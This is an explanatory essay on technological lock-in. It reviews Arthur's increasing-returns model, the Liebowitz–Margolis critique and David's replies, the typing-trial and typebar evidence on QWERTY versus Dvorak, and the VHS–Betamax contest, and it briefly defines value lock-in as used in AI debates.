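# How good is the evidence for technological lock-in, and what follows for AI?

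## What is technological lock-in, and what would prove that it happened?

Technological lock-in occurs when a technology stays dominant because leaving it is costly or requires many people to switch together. The economists Paul David and W. Brian Arthur developed the idea in the 1980s. They argued that early, partly accidental events can determine which technology dominates, and that the market may keep that technology long after those events have stopped mattering. Most of their colleagues expected competition to select the best technology available. QWERTY, the standard keyboard layout, became the most famous example of lock-in.

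Critics accept that markets often stay with the technology they already use, but they dispute inefficient lock-in, the claim that the dominant technology is worse than an alternative even after counting the cost of switching. *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 2013) recounts how the theory soon appeared in antitrust actions, most famously the one against Microsoft. Value lock-in, a term from the debate about artificial intelligence, means something different. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) defines it, following an earlier paper, as an event after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely ever to leave that set.

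### Increasing returns, network effects and switching costs

Many markets have diminishing returns. Norway has only so many good sites for hydroelectric dams, and once power companies have built on the best ones, each further dam costs more, so hydropower and oil end up sharing the market. *W. Brian Arthur*, the Santa Fe Institute's profile of the economist, contrasts this example with Facebook's victory over Myspace. The site with more members was more attractive to join, and each new member made it more attractive still. Economists say a technology has increasing returns when it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it.

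This can happen in more than one way. Makers and users learn from experience, so a widely used machine gets cheaper and more reliable. Users can also benefit directly from each other's presence, which is called a network effect. A messaging app's code, for example, may be no better with a billion users than with a thousand, but the app reaches more of the people each user wants to talk to.

A switching cost is what a user must spend, relearn or give up to change technology. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* (1995), a short online essay, divides these costs into two kinds, the expense of getting, installing and learning something new, and the loss of the old network. Someone who leaves the app that all her friends use loses the old network even if the new app is free and takes a minute to set up. The essay also explains why nobody wants to switch first. A firm that switches alone pays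 for retraining, loses the advantage of using what everyone else uses, and competes against firms that have kept that advantage and spent nothing on retraining. Each firm is therefore right not to switch alone, even though all of them might be better off if they switched together.

Path dependence is a broader idea than lock-in. An outcome is path dependent if it depends on the order of earlier events, and not only on present costs and preferences. The economic historian Puffert points out in *Path Dependence* that some path dependence is trivial, as when a factory keeps an outdated machine because it has already paid for it, and the effect ends when the machine wears out. The effect can last longer when parts have to fit one another. A railway replaces its track and its wagons at different times, and each replacement has to match whatever is still in service, so the distance between the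 rails can stay the same even after every original rail has been replaced.

### Arthur's model of two kinds of adopter

Imagine an island where cars arrive all at once and no driver prefers the left or the right side of the road. At first people drive on both. Then one side gets ahead by chance, the other becomes dangerous, and soon everyone drives on the same side. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, used this example to introduce a mathematical model of the process. Four leading journals rejected the paper over six years, according to the Santa Fe Institute, before the *Economic Journal* published a version in 1989. That version now has more than 13,000 citations, according to Page's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

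In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Nobody owns A or B. Adopters choose one at a time, each when their old equipment gives out, so they can't wait, and they keep what they pick. Half lean towards A and half towards B, and they arrive in random order. An adopter's payoff from a technology is their fixed personal liking for it plus a benefit that increases with each earlier adopter of that technology.

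For example, suppose an A-leaning adopter values A at 20 and B at 10, a B-leaning adopter values A at 10 and B at 20, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. If A has 40 users and B has 25, the next B-leaning adopter would get 10 + 20 = 30 from A and 20 + 12.5 = 32.5 from B, so they pick B. If A has 50 users and B has 29, the same person would get 10 + 25 = 35 from A and only 20 + 14.5 = 34.5 from B, so they pick A. Everyone after them will also pick A, because each new user of A widens the gap.

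Lock-in depends on the size of A's lead, not the size of the market. An adopter who prefers B will choose A once A's lead exceeds the preference gap divided by the benefit per earlier adopter. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online restatement of the model, derives this condition and treats the threshold as a point of no return. Here the gap is 10 and the benefit is 0.5, so the threshold is 20. The adopter is indifferent at a lead of exactly 20 and chooses A at 21, which locks the market in to A.

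Until then, A's lead rises by one when an A-leaning adopter arrives and falls by one when a B-leaning adopter does, like the winnings of a gambler betting on coin tosses. A gambler who must stop at 21 ahead or 21 behind will eventually stop, on average after 21 × 21 = 441 tosses. So one technology is certain to take the market, and at the start each has an even chance. If A gets ten users ahead, its chance rises to 31 in 42, or about three in four. If B-leaning adopters had a preference gap of only 5, A would need a lead of just over 10 to capture them, while B would still need a lead of just over 20 to capture A-leaning adopters. A would then win about two times in three, but B would win the rest with the same people and the same tastes.

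Arthur drew four conclusions. The outcome may be inefficient. An observer who knows everyone's preferences, but not the order in which they arrive, cannot predict it. Small events do not average out as they would under constant or diminishing returns, which would leave each technology in this example with half the market. Finally, the outcome is rigid. When A leads by 40 adopters, it is worth 10 more than B even to a B-leaning adopter, so a subsidy of 5 to each buyer of B changes nobody's choice. The subsidy needed to win B-leaning adopters back grows by 0.5 with every further adopter.

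Whether the model produces lock-in depends on its assumptions. Arthur noted that the two technologies may share the market if the benefits of adoption level off. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2010), in *Competing Technologies*, simulated the model with between 10,000 and 30,000 adopters. Once A had two thirds of the market, they made B ten times as appealing to everybody and A a tenth as appealing, and the lock-in held every time. But when they assumed that adopters overlook any lead smaller than 5% of the market and follow their own taste, lock-in failed to appear in nine runs out of ten. This is because a lead of 60 users was enough to tip the market in their set-up, and among 10,000 users that is 0.6%, which few buyers would notice. Lock-in in the model therefore requires either people who can see small differences in popularity and act on them, or a network effect strong enough to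 be noticed.

### When sensible choices add up to a loss

In the story of the A-leaning and B-leaning adopters, neither outcome is worse than the other, since half of the people would have preferred the losing technology either way. To show that a whole group can lose, Arthur used different payoffs in 1989, which Puffert reproduces, and made all adopters alike. A starts out better, but it improves by only 1 for every ten adopters, while B improves by 3.

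| Earlier adopters of the technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 31 |

The first adopter compares a payoff of 10 from A with 4 from B and takes A. The next adopter also takes A, because its payoff is now slightly more than 10, while B still has no users and its payoff is still 4. By the time A has ninety users, its payoff is 19, and the ninety-first adopter would still get only 4 from B. Nobody has made a mistake, yet if ten people receive each of the payoffs in the table, a hundred adopters of A receive 1,450 in total, and a hundred adopters of B would have received 1,750.

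The economists Liebowitz and Margolis criticized this table in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). They asked what the adopters are assumed to know, and whether an early adopter's payoff keeps rising as others join.

Suppose that it does, as with a telephone or any other shared standard. Then B is better for everyone if the final number of users exceeds thirty, and adopters who know the table and expect a large market will choose B from the start. This reply holds only if each adopter also expects the others to choose B, since a person who adopts it alone gets 4. Arthur had already remarked that expectations about the likely winner can be self-fulfilling even when there is little basis for them.

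If early adopters instead keep the payoff they got on the day they adopted, everyone would rather wait, and it is unclear why anybody goes first. Arthur deals with this by assuming that the old equipment has broken down. B also needs a much larger market before the group as a whole would have gained from it. Liebowitz and Margolis say fifty adopters, but adding up the table's columns, with ten people in each, gives seventy.

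Their more damaging point is that an owner of B could sell it below cost to the first customers and earn the money back from later ones. Because B creates more wealth in the end, its owner could afford to outbid the owner of A. Landowners do something similar when they offer cheap leases to the first firms in a new district. Arthur's model excludes this by assuming that the technologies have no owners. So the table proves that inefficient lock-in is possible, but the place to look for it is in markets where buyers cannot see far ahead and nobody stands to profit from promoting the better technology.

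### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis thought that writers on the subject were running different claims together, and they separated three.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects, but nobody would have gained from a different one. For example, a person who once parted his hair on the left for no particular reason may do so for life. The contest between A-leaning and B-leaning adopters is also first-degree.

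In second-degree path dependence, people choose as well as they can with what they know, and later learn that another path would have been better. If no one in the economy knew the payoffs in Arthur's table, A's victory would be an example. People may regret the result, and it may be expensive to change, even though nobody was at fault.

Third-degree path dependence is a remediable error, in which people choose a worse option even though they could have known at the time that it was worse and avoided it at acceptable cost. Liebowitz and Margolis also include the case in which everyone would gain by switching now, even after paying all the costs of switching, but nobody switches.

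Only remediable error shows a market failure, because a market fails when some feasible arrangement would have done better with the same resources and knowledge. In a first-degree case no better option existed, and in a second-degree case one did, but a government with the same information would have picked the same technology. The costs of organising a change also count. If ten million users would each gain a little from a new standard, but getting them all to agree would use up the gain, then on this view they are already in the best position available. Liebowitz and Margolis complain that the literature gives many examples of the two weaker degrees and then lets readers believe in the strongest. Their warning is fair, because evidence that history mattered doesn't establish that anything went wrong.

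*Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (David, 2000) argues that critics use the wrong test for lock-in. David defines lock-in as a system entering a region it cannot leave without an outside shock, whether or not a better region exists. The critics' test, third-degree path dependence, requires that people know they would all gain by moving, even after covering every cost of the move, and still do not move. Rational people would be unlikely to stay in that position for long. In David's reading, the critics find that serious lock-in is rare because they have defined it so that it almost cannot occur.

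David also objects that the cost of switching can itself result from the early choice. Suppose that a hundred users of a poor standard would each gain 10 from a better one, that retraining costs 6 per user, and that organising the joint move costs 500. The gain is 1,000 and the cost 1,100, so staying is efficient. But if choosing the better standard at the beginning would have cost nothing extra, the early choice created the 1,100 cost, and a test that counts this cost only as a reason to stay will miss the loss. David's example is the money that firms spent on repairing old software before the year 2000. National accounts treat such repairs as productive investment, although part of the spending was the deferred cost of hasty decisions.

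Liebowitz and Margolis partly answer this, because their third degree also covers improvements that were once feasible and no longer are. But they insist that someone must have known about the improvement, or could have found out, at the time. The two sides disagree mainly about this requirement. Puffert notes that the cases put forward by believers in path dependence typically involve poor foresight. By the critics' standard, these are blameless accidents. Puffert also notes that David worried as early as 1987 about markets becoming committed to a technology before anyone knows the payoffs. David therefore advises governments to delay irreversible commitments until more information is available, rather than pick winners.

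The right standard depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to blame or regulate a market has good reason to ask for remediable error, but second-degree cases are enough evidence that a society can get stuck with a technology it would rather not have. In *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, Lewin (2001), who largely sides with the critics, found that the two camps often fail to address each other's arguments and traced the whole dispute to a disagreement about policy.

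### Four tests for a case of lock-in

A historical case has to pass four tests before it can count as inefficient lock-in.

1. Was the early choice contingent? Small events must have been able to send the market the other way. This does not require that anyone acted at random. David stresses that the people who started these processes usually had sound business reasons, but reasons that had little to do with the larger system that later grew up around their choice. A single history is weak evidence on this point, since nobody can run it again, and for that reason Vergne and Durand (2010) urged researchers to rely less on case studies and more on simulations, experiments and explicit counterfactuals.

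2. Did adoption feed on itself? There should be an identifiable gain from other people's use, through learning or through a network, and it should have been large enough to override people's own preferences. Long survival is not sufficient. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine, the ring and the mule, shared the market into the 1920s because each suited different grades of cotton, an example that Arthur gives of competition without lock-in.

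3. Was the loser better on what users valued? Engineers may prize a quality that buyers hardly care about. Purchases alone cannot answer the question, because under increasing returns people buy the popular product for its popularity, and the winner would always come out as the best. The evidence has to come from somewhere else, for instance from controlled trials or from what people chose while the rivals were still about equally common. There is a further difficulty, in that the loser stopped improving when it lost. A fair comparison would be with what it might have become, and that is guesswork to some degree.

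4. Did switching cost less than it would have gained? The cost includes new equipment, retraining and the effort of getting everyone to move together. David's objection is a reason to do this sum for two dates, the time when the choice was still open and the time when the better alternative had become plain. A case that passes at the earlier date, on knowledge that people then had, is a remediable error. If the better option was cheap at the start but nobody could have recognised it, the loss is real and the error is of the second degree.

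A case that passes only the tests of contingency and self-reinforcement is still lock-in caused by history, but it gives no reason to think that anyone is worse off.

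## Is QWERTY a worse keyboard that survived by accident?

The top row of letters on most English-language keyboards begins with QWERTY, although computers don't require that order. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traced the layout to a mechanical fault in the typewriters of the 1870s and argued that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". Whether QWERTY became the standard by accident is a question about nineteenth-century history, separate from whether people type less well on it than on its rivals.

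### How David explains the standard

Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. Each key of his machine swung a metal typebar up against the underside of the paper, where the typist could not see what it printed. When a typebar stuck near the printing point, every later keystroke hammered the same letter onto the page, and the typist found out only by lifting the carriage. Sholes began with an alphabetical keyboard and spent about six years rearranging the letters so the typebars would clash less often. The arms maker Remington took on manufacturing the typewriter in 1873, and its mechanics made some of the last changes to the layout.

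The typewriter sold poorly at first. It cost $125, the business was close to bankruptcy in 1878, and David estimates that the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Inventors had found ways to build a typewriter without typebars. Two such machines, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, came with an "Ideal" keyboard that put the letters DHIATENSOR in one row. Those ten letters can spell more than 70% of English words.

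In David's account, QWERTY won because of touch typing. Typists took up touch typing in the late 1880s, and from the start they learned it on Remington's QWERTY layout. Offices got more use from a typewriter if typists already knew its keyboard, and typists had better job prospects if they knew the keyboard most offices owned, so each group's choices reinforced the other's. Manufacturers could fit a different keyboard cheaply, but trained typists could not easily relearn theirs, and employers had little reason to pay for a skill that a typist could take to another firm. So the manufacturers adapted to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option, even though their machines had never needed it.

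August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, and W. L. Dealey patented a rival layout in 1936, about forty years after the market had settled. It puts the vowels under the left hand and the consonants that usually go with them under the right, so the hands alternate. Shipman, who favours the layout, explains that a finger of one hand can move into position while the other hand is striking a key. David's case that Dvorak's layout was superior consisted of speed records, an Apple advertisement that promised 20% to 40% faster typing, and a Navy experiment in which retraining paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

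### What the typing trials found

In the Navy experiment of 1944, fourteen typists practised on newly overhauled Dvorak machines for two hours a day. After 83 hours, their average speed had risen from 32 words a minute to 56, a gain of 75%. Eighteen others, who practised on QWERTY, started at 29 words a minute and improved by 28%. Liebowitz and Margolis had great trouble finding the report, although several academics had cited it. They recount in *Typing Errors*, a version of their research for the magazine Reason, that they finally found a copy at a Dvorak society in Vermont.

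Liebowitz and Margolis found several problems with the report on the Navy's experiment. It does not explain how the Navy chose the typists. The Dvorak group typed worse than their above-average dexterity would suggest, so practice on any keyboard might have helped them a lot, and the report gives no dexterity scores for the QWERTY group. The experimenters also calculated the two gains differently. They compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak group, but the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group, which raised the QWERTY group's starting speed and lowered its final one. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the averaging at the start alone cut the QWERTY gain by almost half. Correcting for it would raise that gain from 28% to roughly 50%, still below the Dvorak group's 75%. The averaging at the end lowered the QWERTY gain further, but the report doesn't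 include the data needed to calculate by how much.

Dvorak himself ran the experiment, according to a later investigator. He was then a lieutenant commander and the Navy's leading expert on time and motion studies, and he owned the patent. The trial was also unfair, and its result is hard to believe for another reason. If ten days of faster typing repaid the cost of retraining, employers would have recovered that cost more than twenty times in the first year, but hardly any retrained their typists. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports that the Navy did order several thousand Dvorak typewriters, but that the Treasury Department blocked the order.

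In the mid-1950s the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, commissioned a new trial from Earle Strong of Pennsylvania State University. Ten government typists retrained on Dvorak for four hours a day, and they needed well over 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speeds. They then kept practising while ten QWERTY typists of similar skill began extra training on QWERTY. The QWERTY group improved faster. Strong also found the Dvorak typists less accurate, and he advised the government to pay for more QWERTY training instead.

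Critics of QWERTY can fairly object to this trial too. Each group had only ten people, and all of them already typed on QWERTY, so the Dvorak group had old habits to suppress. The second phase also compared typists who had just finished a hundred hours of intensive practice with typists who were starting theirs, and early practice usually brings the quickest gains. Strong had once chaired the office machine section of the American Standards Association, which Dvorak's supporters were pressing to change the standard, so he was not a complete outsider. But he had no patent at stake, and his trial's design matched the choice that an employer faced. The trial is good evidence that retraining experienced typists does not pay, but weak evidence about which layout is better to learn first.

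Comparisons of beginners ought to settle that, and Dvorak had published some in 1936. He compared children learning his layout at a University of Chicago school with pupils learning QWERTY at ordinary high schools. The two groups differed in age and ability, took different tests and had lessons of different lengths, so the results cannot separate the effect of the keyboard from that of the school.

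Later researchers found much smaller differences than the Navy had. The Reason article describes two retraining studies from the 1970s, at Western Electric and at Oregon State University. *Why Alphabetic Keyboards Are Not Easy to Use* (Norman and Fisher, 1981) reviews calculations by Kinkead and by Card, Moran and Newell, and adds its own simulation.

| Estimate | Method | Typing speed on Dvorak |
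|---|---|---|
| Western Electric, 1973 | Six typists after 104 hours of retraining | 2.6% above their old QWERTY speed |
| Oregon State, 1978 | Typists after 100 hours of retraining | Up to 97.6% of their old QWERTY speed |
| Kinkead, 1975 | Calculation from the time between keystrokes | 2.6% above QWERTY |
| Card, Moran and Newell, 1981 | A more general version of Kinkead's calculation | Up to 11% above QWERTY |
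| Norman and Fisher, 1981 | Simulation of a skilled typist's hands | 5.4% above QWERTY |

Neither retraining study had a control group that practiced on QWERTY for the same number of hours, so even the 2.6% gain at Western Electric may have come from practice. The calculations avoid this problem, but they depend on a model of how people type. Norman and Fisher's program simulated fingers typing the same text on each layout. Dvorak was faster in the simulation because 67% of the typing falls on the middle row and the two hands share the work almost equally, while QWERTY puts most of the typing on the top row and gives the left hand 57% of it. This slowed QWERTY only a little because it often puts successive letters under opposite hands, which is faster than using one hand twice. The alphabetical layouts were 2% to 9% slower than QWERTY.

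The same researchers also tried to test people who could not type, giving twelve students ten minutes on each keyboard. The students averaged 388 letters on one alphabetical layout, 373 on another and 357 on a random one, but 648 on QWERTY, because even these "non-typists" had used it before. It is therefore hard to find people who are equally new to Dvorak and QWERTY.

Galbraith and Kay go further than Norman and Fisher and rank QWERTY above Dvorak, arguing that QWERTY's common letter combinations alternate better between the hands. But they considered only the ten most common pairs and five most common triples, and did not time any typists. Norman and Fisher simulated typing a whole passage, and their results favoured Dvorak. The most reasonable estimate is that Dvorak has an advantage of around 5%, though it could have none. There is no good evidence for a gain of 20% to 40%.

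### Early competition between keyboards

In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) concluded from the typing studies that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. They also disputed the history. In one popular version, QWERTY owes its victory to a contest in Cincinnati in July 1888. Frank McGurrin, supposedly the only touch typist in the world, happened to own a Remington, and he easily beat a man who hunted for the keys on a Caligraph, which had a different layout.

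A search of the *New York Times* for 1888 and 1889 turned up many such contests. A week after the Cincinnati contest, McGurrin won in New York with 95.8 words a minute, but May Orr managed 95.2 and a third typist 93.8. In February 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, and a colleague typed 129 blindfolded. So there were other touch typists besides McGurrin, and at least one machine besides the Remington allowed fast typing.

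David's article does not mention the contest, so this evidence weakens the popular story more than it weakens his. It also does not prove the conclusion Liebowitz and Margolis draw from it, that other keyboards had their chance and could not surpass QWERTY. Osborne, using a Caligraph, typed far faster than McGurrin, although he may have had easier text, and the Caligraph's layout still disappeared.

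Their better argument is that a company with a faster keyboard could have trained typists on it and supplied them along with the machine. In the 1880s and 1890s, most offices that bought a typewriter had no typists yet, and most typists were learning from scratch. Manufacturers ran placement services for typists as late as 1923. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes their complaint that models of lock-in leave out everything entrepreneurs do to win customers, such as rentals, guarantees, mergers and advertising. Dvorak was the kind of owner they have in mind, since he held a patent and eagerly sought publicity, and he failed. This suggests that his layout had no large advantage, although by then most typists and machines already used QWERTY.

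Mergers played a part in QWERTY's history that supports neither side. Yasuoka and Yasuoka (2010) point out in *On the Prehistory of QWERTY* that five leading manufacturers, including Remington and Caligraph, came under the Union Typewriter Company in 1893. All five adopted QWERTY, and by 1898 it was the de facto standard. David had dismissed conspiracy and stressed the separate decisions of many buyers and sellers, while Liebowitz and Margolis treat QWERTY's success as the result of competition. But in the years when the market settled, a trust owned several of the main competitors. The trust may have chosen QWERTY because typists already used it, as David would expect, but QWERTY's success under those conditions is weaker evidence of its quality than success among independent firms would be.

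### Did QWERTY solve the jamming problem?

The economist Neil Kay studied how the layout affected the typewriter's mechanism. In the early Remingtons, 44 typebars hung in a ring, and two neighbouring bars were liable to jam if the typist struck them in quick succession. Kay tested this repeatedly on an 1896 Remington and confirmed that one bar between them was enough to prevent a jam. Bars for numerals and punctuation could separate the letters, but 26 of the 44 bars carried letters, so some letters had to be neighbours.

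Kay shows in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* that the neighbouring letters on the 1896 machine formed a single chain, QAZSXDCFVGBHNJMK. Letters next to each other in this chain are rarely next to each other in English words. For example, H and N are both very common but hardly ever occur together except in names like John. Kay calls this the infrequency principle. It works better than the method many histories credit to Sholes, which was to list the most common letter pairs and move them apart. QWERTY separates those pairs no better than the alphabetical keyboard he started with.

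Kay then counted how often typing a real text would have used neighbouring bars in succession. For Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which has about 145,000 words, Galbraith and Kay count 146 cases with QWERTY, or one in every thousand words. With the Dvorak layout, the same machine would have had 2,358, or one in about sixty words. Kay got a similar result from Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, with 158 for QWERTY, 5,099 for Dvorak and 9,649 for an alphabetical keyboard.

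These counts make it very unlikely that the letters were arranged purely by chance, but historians still disagree about how much of the layout Sholes planned. Yasuoka and Yasuoka find no consistent policy behind it. In their reconstruction, the first customers were telegraph operators, and the keyboard changed repeatedly to suit them. For instance, S moved close to Z and E because the American Morse signal for Z was easy to confuse with SE. Other changes were compromises with manufacturers, and in 1882 Remington's sales company moved M and swapped C with X to get around old patents. Yasuoka and Yasuoka also object that E and R, the second most common pair in English, were neighbours in the ring. Their own measurements weaken this objection. They found that the two bars were 16 degrees apart, but neighbours in a ring of 44 are only about 8 degrees apart, so there was one bar between E and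 R. None of the thirty common pairs they measured was closer.

Galbraith and Kay read about six hundred letters and other papers of Sholes and his partner, James Densmore, and found only a few minor remarks about the layout. They infer that the two men were guarding a trade secret, since a patent would have revealed the principle to competitors. The lack of discussion is weak evidence for a secret, and in November 1872 Densmore wrote that the new keyboard made "little or no difference". Kay's more direct evidence, in *QWERTY and the search for optimality*, is that one of the developers kept applying the principle in later attempts to improve the machine. Sholes probably understood what he was doing with the typebars, even if other parts of the layout have other causes.

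This evidence concerns a typewriter design that went out of use long ago. Typewriters with visible print arrived in the mid-1890s and replaced those with a ring of hidden typebars over the next two decades, and computers have no typebars. Dvorak's layout would have jammed a Remington sixteen times as often as QWERTY, but that is irrelevant to which layout is better on a laptop. The difference in jamming does refute the belief that Sholes arranged the keys to slow typists down. He wanted speed, and his letters to the Densmores are full of estimates of words per minute.

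### The replies of David and Arthur

Kay published his typebar analysis in *Research Policy* in 2013 as "Rerun the tape of history and QWERTY always wins". Arthur, Margolis and Vergne commented on it, and Kay applied his method to French and German at Margolis's suggestion. He argues that the French AZERTY, the German QWERTZ and the Italian QZERTY each move a few letters so that neighbouring bars still carry letter pairs that are rare in that language. Liebowitz and Margolis had taken QWERTY's spread abroad as a sign of its quality. Kay's finding supports them for typebar machines, but the reason it gives for the spread no longer applies because modern keyboards have no typebars.

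Arthur remarked in his comment that the keyboard had become a proxy war over the role of government in the economy. This may explain why people have drawn such different lessons from the same facts. Two years earlier, for example, Kay himself had read his evidence about the origins of QWERTY as strong support for David and Arthur, in *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011).

That reading is defensible, because David never said that the layout was random. He himself explained it as a remedy for jamming, and an accident in his sense can be a sensible decision. Sholes was trying to stop typebars from clashing, and a layout that did this well could still be a poor one for people who later typed on machines without typebars.

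In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) refused to argue over the typing trials and called the obsession with this one case silly. He also thought that the burden of proof lay with his critics. When each adoption encourages more, economic theory gives no reason to presume that the best product wins, so anyone who believes that QWERTY is the best should have to show it. The economist Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not yet adopted a better keyboard. David found the question circular because it assumes that markets correct their own failures. Such a company would also be counting a retraining cost that the early choice of QWERTY had created. He added that a comparison made today would miss any disadvantage the layout had during the decades of manual typewriters.

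David's answer to McCloskey is good, and it applies equally to Strong's trial. His argument about the burden of proof is weaker. If theory does not settle whether the best keyboard won, David needed evidence for his claim that QWERTY was the wrong system. He had relied on a Navy result, which he did not defend in his reply.

### Applying the four tests

QWERTY only partly passes the test of contingency. A keyboard that jammed constantly would probably have failed in the 1880s, so Remington's success was not mere luck. But Galbraith and Kay acknowledge that Sholes could have swapped several letters without causing more jams. They tried ten such swaps and argue that none would have alternated the hands better than QWERTY, though some did equally well. The machine also nearly failed commercially in 1878. Typists could easily have ended up learning a somewhat different layout.

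There is good evidence that QWERTY's adoption was self-reinforcing. Offices bought the keyboard that typists knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. Even manufacturers whose machines had no typebars switched to QWERTY, although it was designed for typebars. The trust of 1893 complicates this explanation but doesn't replace it.

The weakest part of the case is the claim that the losing keyboard was better. Dvorak's speed advantage is small if it exists, and users wanted more than speed. According to Galbraith and Kay, early typists often qualified for a job at 30 or 40 words a minute with few errors, and had little to gain by going much faster. None of these trials included the Ideal keyboard, which did compete with QWERTY when the market was still open.

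In the 1890s nobody could have chosen Dvorak's layout, because it did not exist, and nobody had shown the Ideal layout to be better than QWERTY. On the present evidence, then, choosing QWERTY was not a remediable error, and it could at most be a second-degree case. By the time Dvorak's layout appeared, switching to it meant about a hundred hours of retraining for each typist.

Software has since removed the other obstacles to switching. The Apple IIc of the 1980s had a switch that changed its keyboard to Dvorak, and almost any computer can now do the same for free. Users also have little need to switch together, because a document looks the same whichever layout its author used. Digitopoly's *Vox gets QWERTY wrong* (2017) asks why QWERTY survives now that there is no cartel, typing school or typewriter. Galbraith and Kay regard QWERTY's survival as perhaps the strongest evidence that it is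 not an inferior standard held in place by history.

QWERTY has survived even though people can remap their keyboards. This rules out a very large advantage for Dvorak, such as the Navy reported, but it doesn't show whether Dvorak has a small advantage or none. Suppose that a person types for an hour every day and would be 5% faster on Dvorak. They would save just under three minutes a day, or about 17 hours a year, so they would need nearly six years to recover a hundred hours of retraining. If the gain were 2.6%, they would need about eleven. They could do some useful work while retraining, which would shorten the wait, but many people would still sensibly decline to switch, just as they would if the two layouts were equally good.

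A child who has not learned any layout has nothing to relearn, so even a small gain would be worth having over a lifetime. The remaining lock-in mostly affects these children, because the keyboards at school and at home are printed with QWERTY. But the loss is small for most people. Dhakal and colleagues, whose 2018 study Galbraith and Kay cite, recorded 136 million keystrokes from 168,000 volunteers. The largest of the eight groups they identified consisted of slow, careful typists, for whom a few per cent hardly matters. Typists could also gain more from changes that left the letters where they were. Kinkead estimated in 1975 that they would gain at least 7% from not having to press the return key at the end of each line, which word processors have since made unnecessary.

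## Did the worse video format win?

Sony launched Betamax, a video cassette recorder (VCR) for the home, in Japan in spring 1975. JVC, a smaller Japanese company, launched VHS in October 1976. The machines worked much the same way, but neither could play the other's tapes. Within ten years VHS had taken nearly the whole market, and many people came to believe that the better format had lost. That belief is easier to check than the one about QWERTY, because *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) gives production figures for every year of the contest.

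### How VHS overtook Betamax

Several companies besides Sony made machines in Sony's format, Beta, and many more made VHS machines.

| Year | Beta machines made (thousands) | VHS machines made (thousands) | VHS share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| 1976 | 175 | 110 | 39% |
| 1977 | 424 | 339 | 44% |
| 1978 | 594 | 878 | 60% |
| 1979 | 851 | 1,336 | 61% |
| 1980 | 1,489 | 2,922 | 66% |
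| 1981 | 3,020 | 6,478 | 68% |
| 1982 | 3,717 | 9,417 | 72% |
| 1983 | 4,572 | 13,645 | 75% |
| 1984 | 6,042 | 23,464 | 80% |
| 1985 | 3,387 | 40,977 | 92% |
| 1986 | 1,106 | 29,553 | 96% |
| 1987 | 669 | 39,767 | 98% |
| 1988 | 148 | 44,761 | 99.7% |

Although Beta's market share was falling, its production grew every year until 1984 and then collapsed. Zenith, the leading American brand of colour television, switched to VHS in the spring of 1984, and Sony itself began making VHS recorders in 1988, according to a teaching case from NYU Stern.

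The formats differed most in how long they could record. At launch, a Betamax recorded for one hour and a VHS machine for two. Sony reached two hours in March 1977, but its new model was not compatible with the one-hour Betamax, so Sony lost some of its advantage from starting first. Later that year Matsushita, JVC's parent company, released a four-hour VHS machine for the American market. Sony passed it in March 1979 with four and a half hours, and Matsushita reached six that August.

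### Did rental shops decide the contest?

In 1990, Arthur used the contest between VHS and Beta as a simple example of increasing returns. In his account, the formats appeared at about the same time and began with roughly equal market shares, which fluctuated because of luck and corporate manoeuvring. Then VHS got far enough ahead for its lead to reinforce itself. The more homes had a VHS recorder, the more VHS films video shops stocked, and the more reason the next buyer had to choose VHS. Arthur added that if Beta was technically superior, the market had not reached the best outcome.

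The production figures do not fit the first half of this account. Beta had the market to itself for more than a year, and VHS's share rose every year. The shops also came too late to explain how VHS got ahead. In the late 1970s, three quarters of American VCR owners bought no prerecorded films. They mostly used their machines to record television programmes, and they could easily buy blank tapes in either format. Even in 1983, when VHS had been ahead for five years, 40% of owners never used prerecorded tapes and only 8% called them important.

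Recorded films affected how the contest ended. Their sales and rentals doubled every year from 1982 to 1986, and VHS already dominated the trade. A leading American producer of film cassettes had the equipment to copy 2.4 VHS tapes for every Beta tape, partly because RCA, which sold VHS recorders, gave away two of the producer's films with each machine. Cusumano and colleagues think that without the rental business, VHS would probably still have won in the long run, but Beta might have survived as a second format.

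### Which format had the better picture?

The belief that Betamax had the better picture has lasted. Smithsonian magazine's *This Revolutionary but Largely Forgotten Video Recorder Debuted 50 Years Ago* says Betamax had higher resolution but was heavier and more expensive.

Tests at the time gave mixed results on which format had the better picture. Liebowitz and Margolis cite a 1989 review by Bruce Klopfenstein, who found that the American magazine *Consumer Reports* had rated VHS's picture higher in two comparisons, rated Beta's higher in one, and seen no difference in a fourth. He also cited two technical experts who rejected the idea that Beta's picture was better. The four magazine comparisons are weak evidence, since each covered particular models, and Sony, JVC and Matsushita released more than a hundred between 1975 and 1985. Cusumano and colleagues judge that VHS's picture was not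 superior and that Beta's may have been. The Independent Institute, summarising a later book by Liebowitz and Margolis, reports that Beta's picture was technically better but that viewers could not see the difference on the televisions of the late 1970s.

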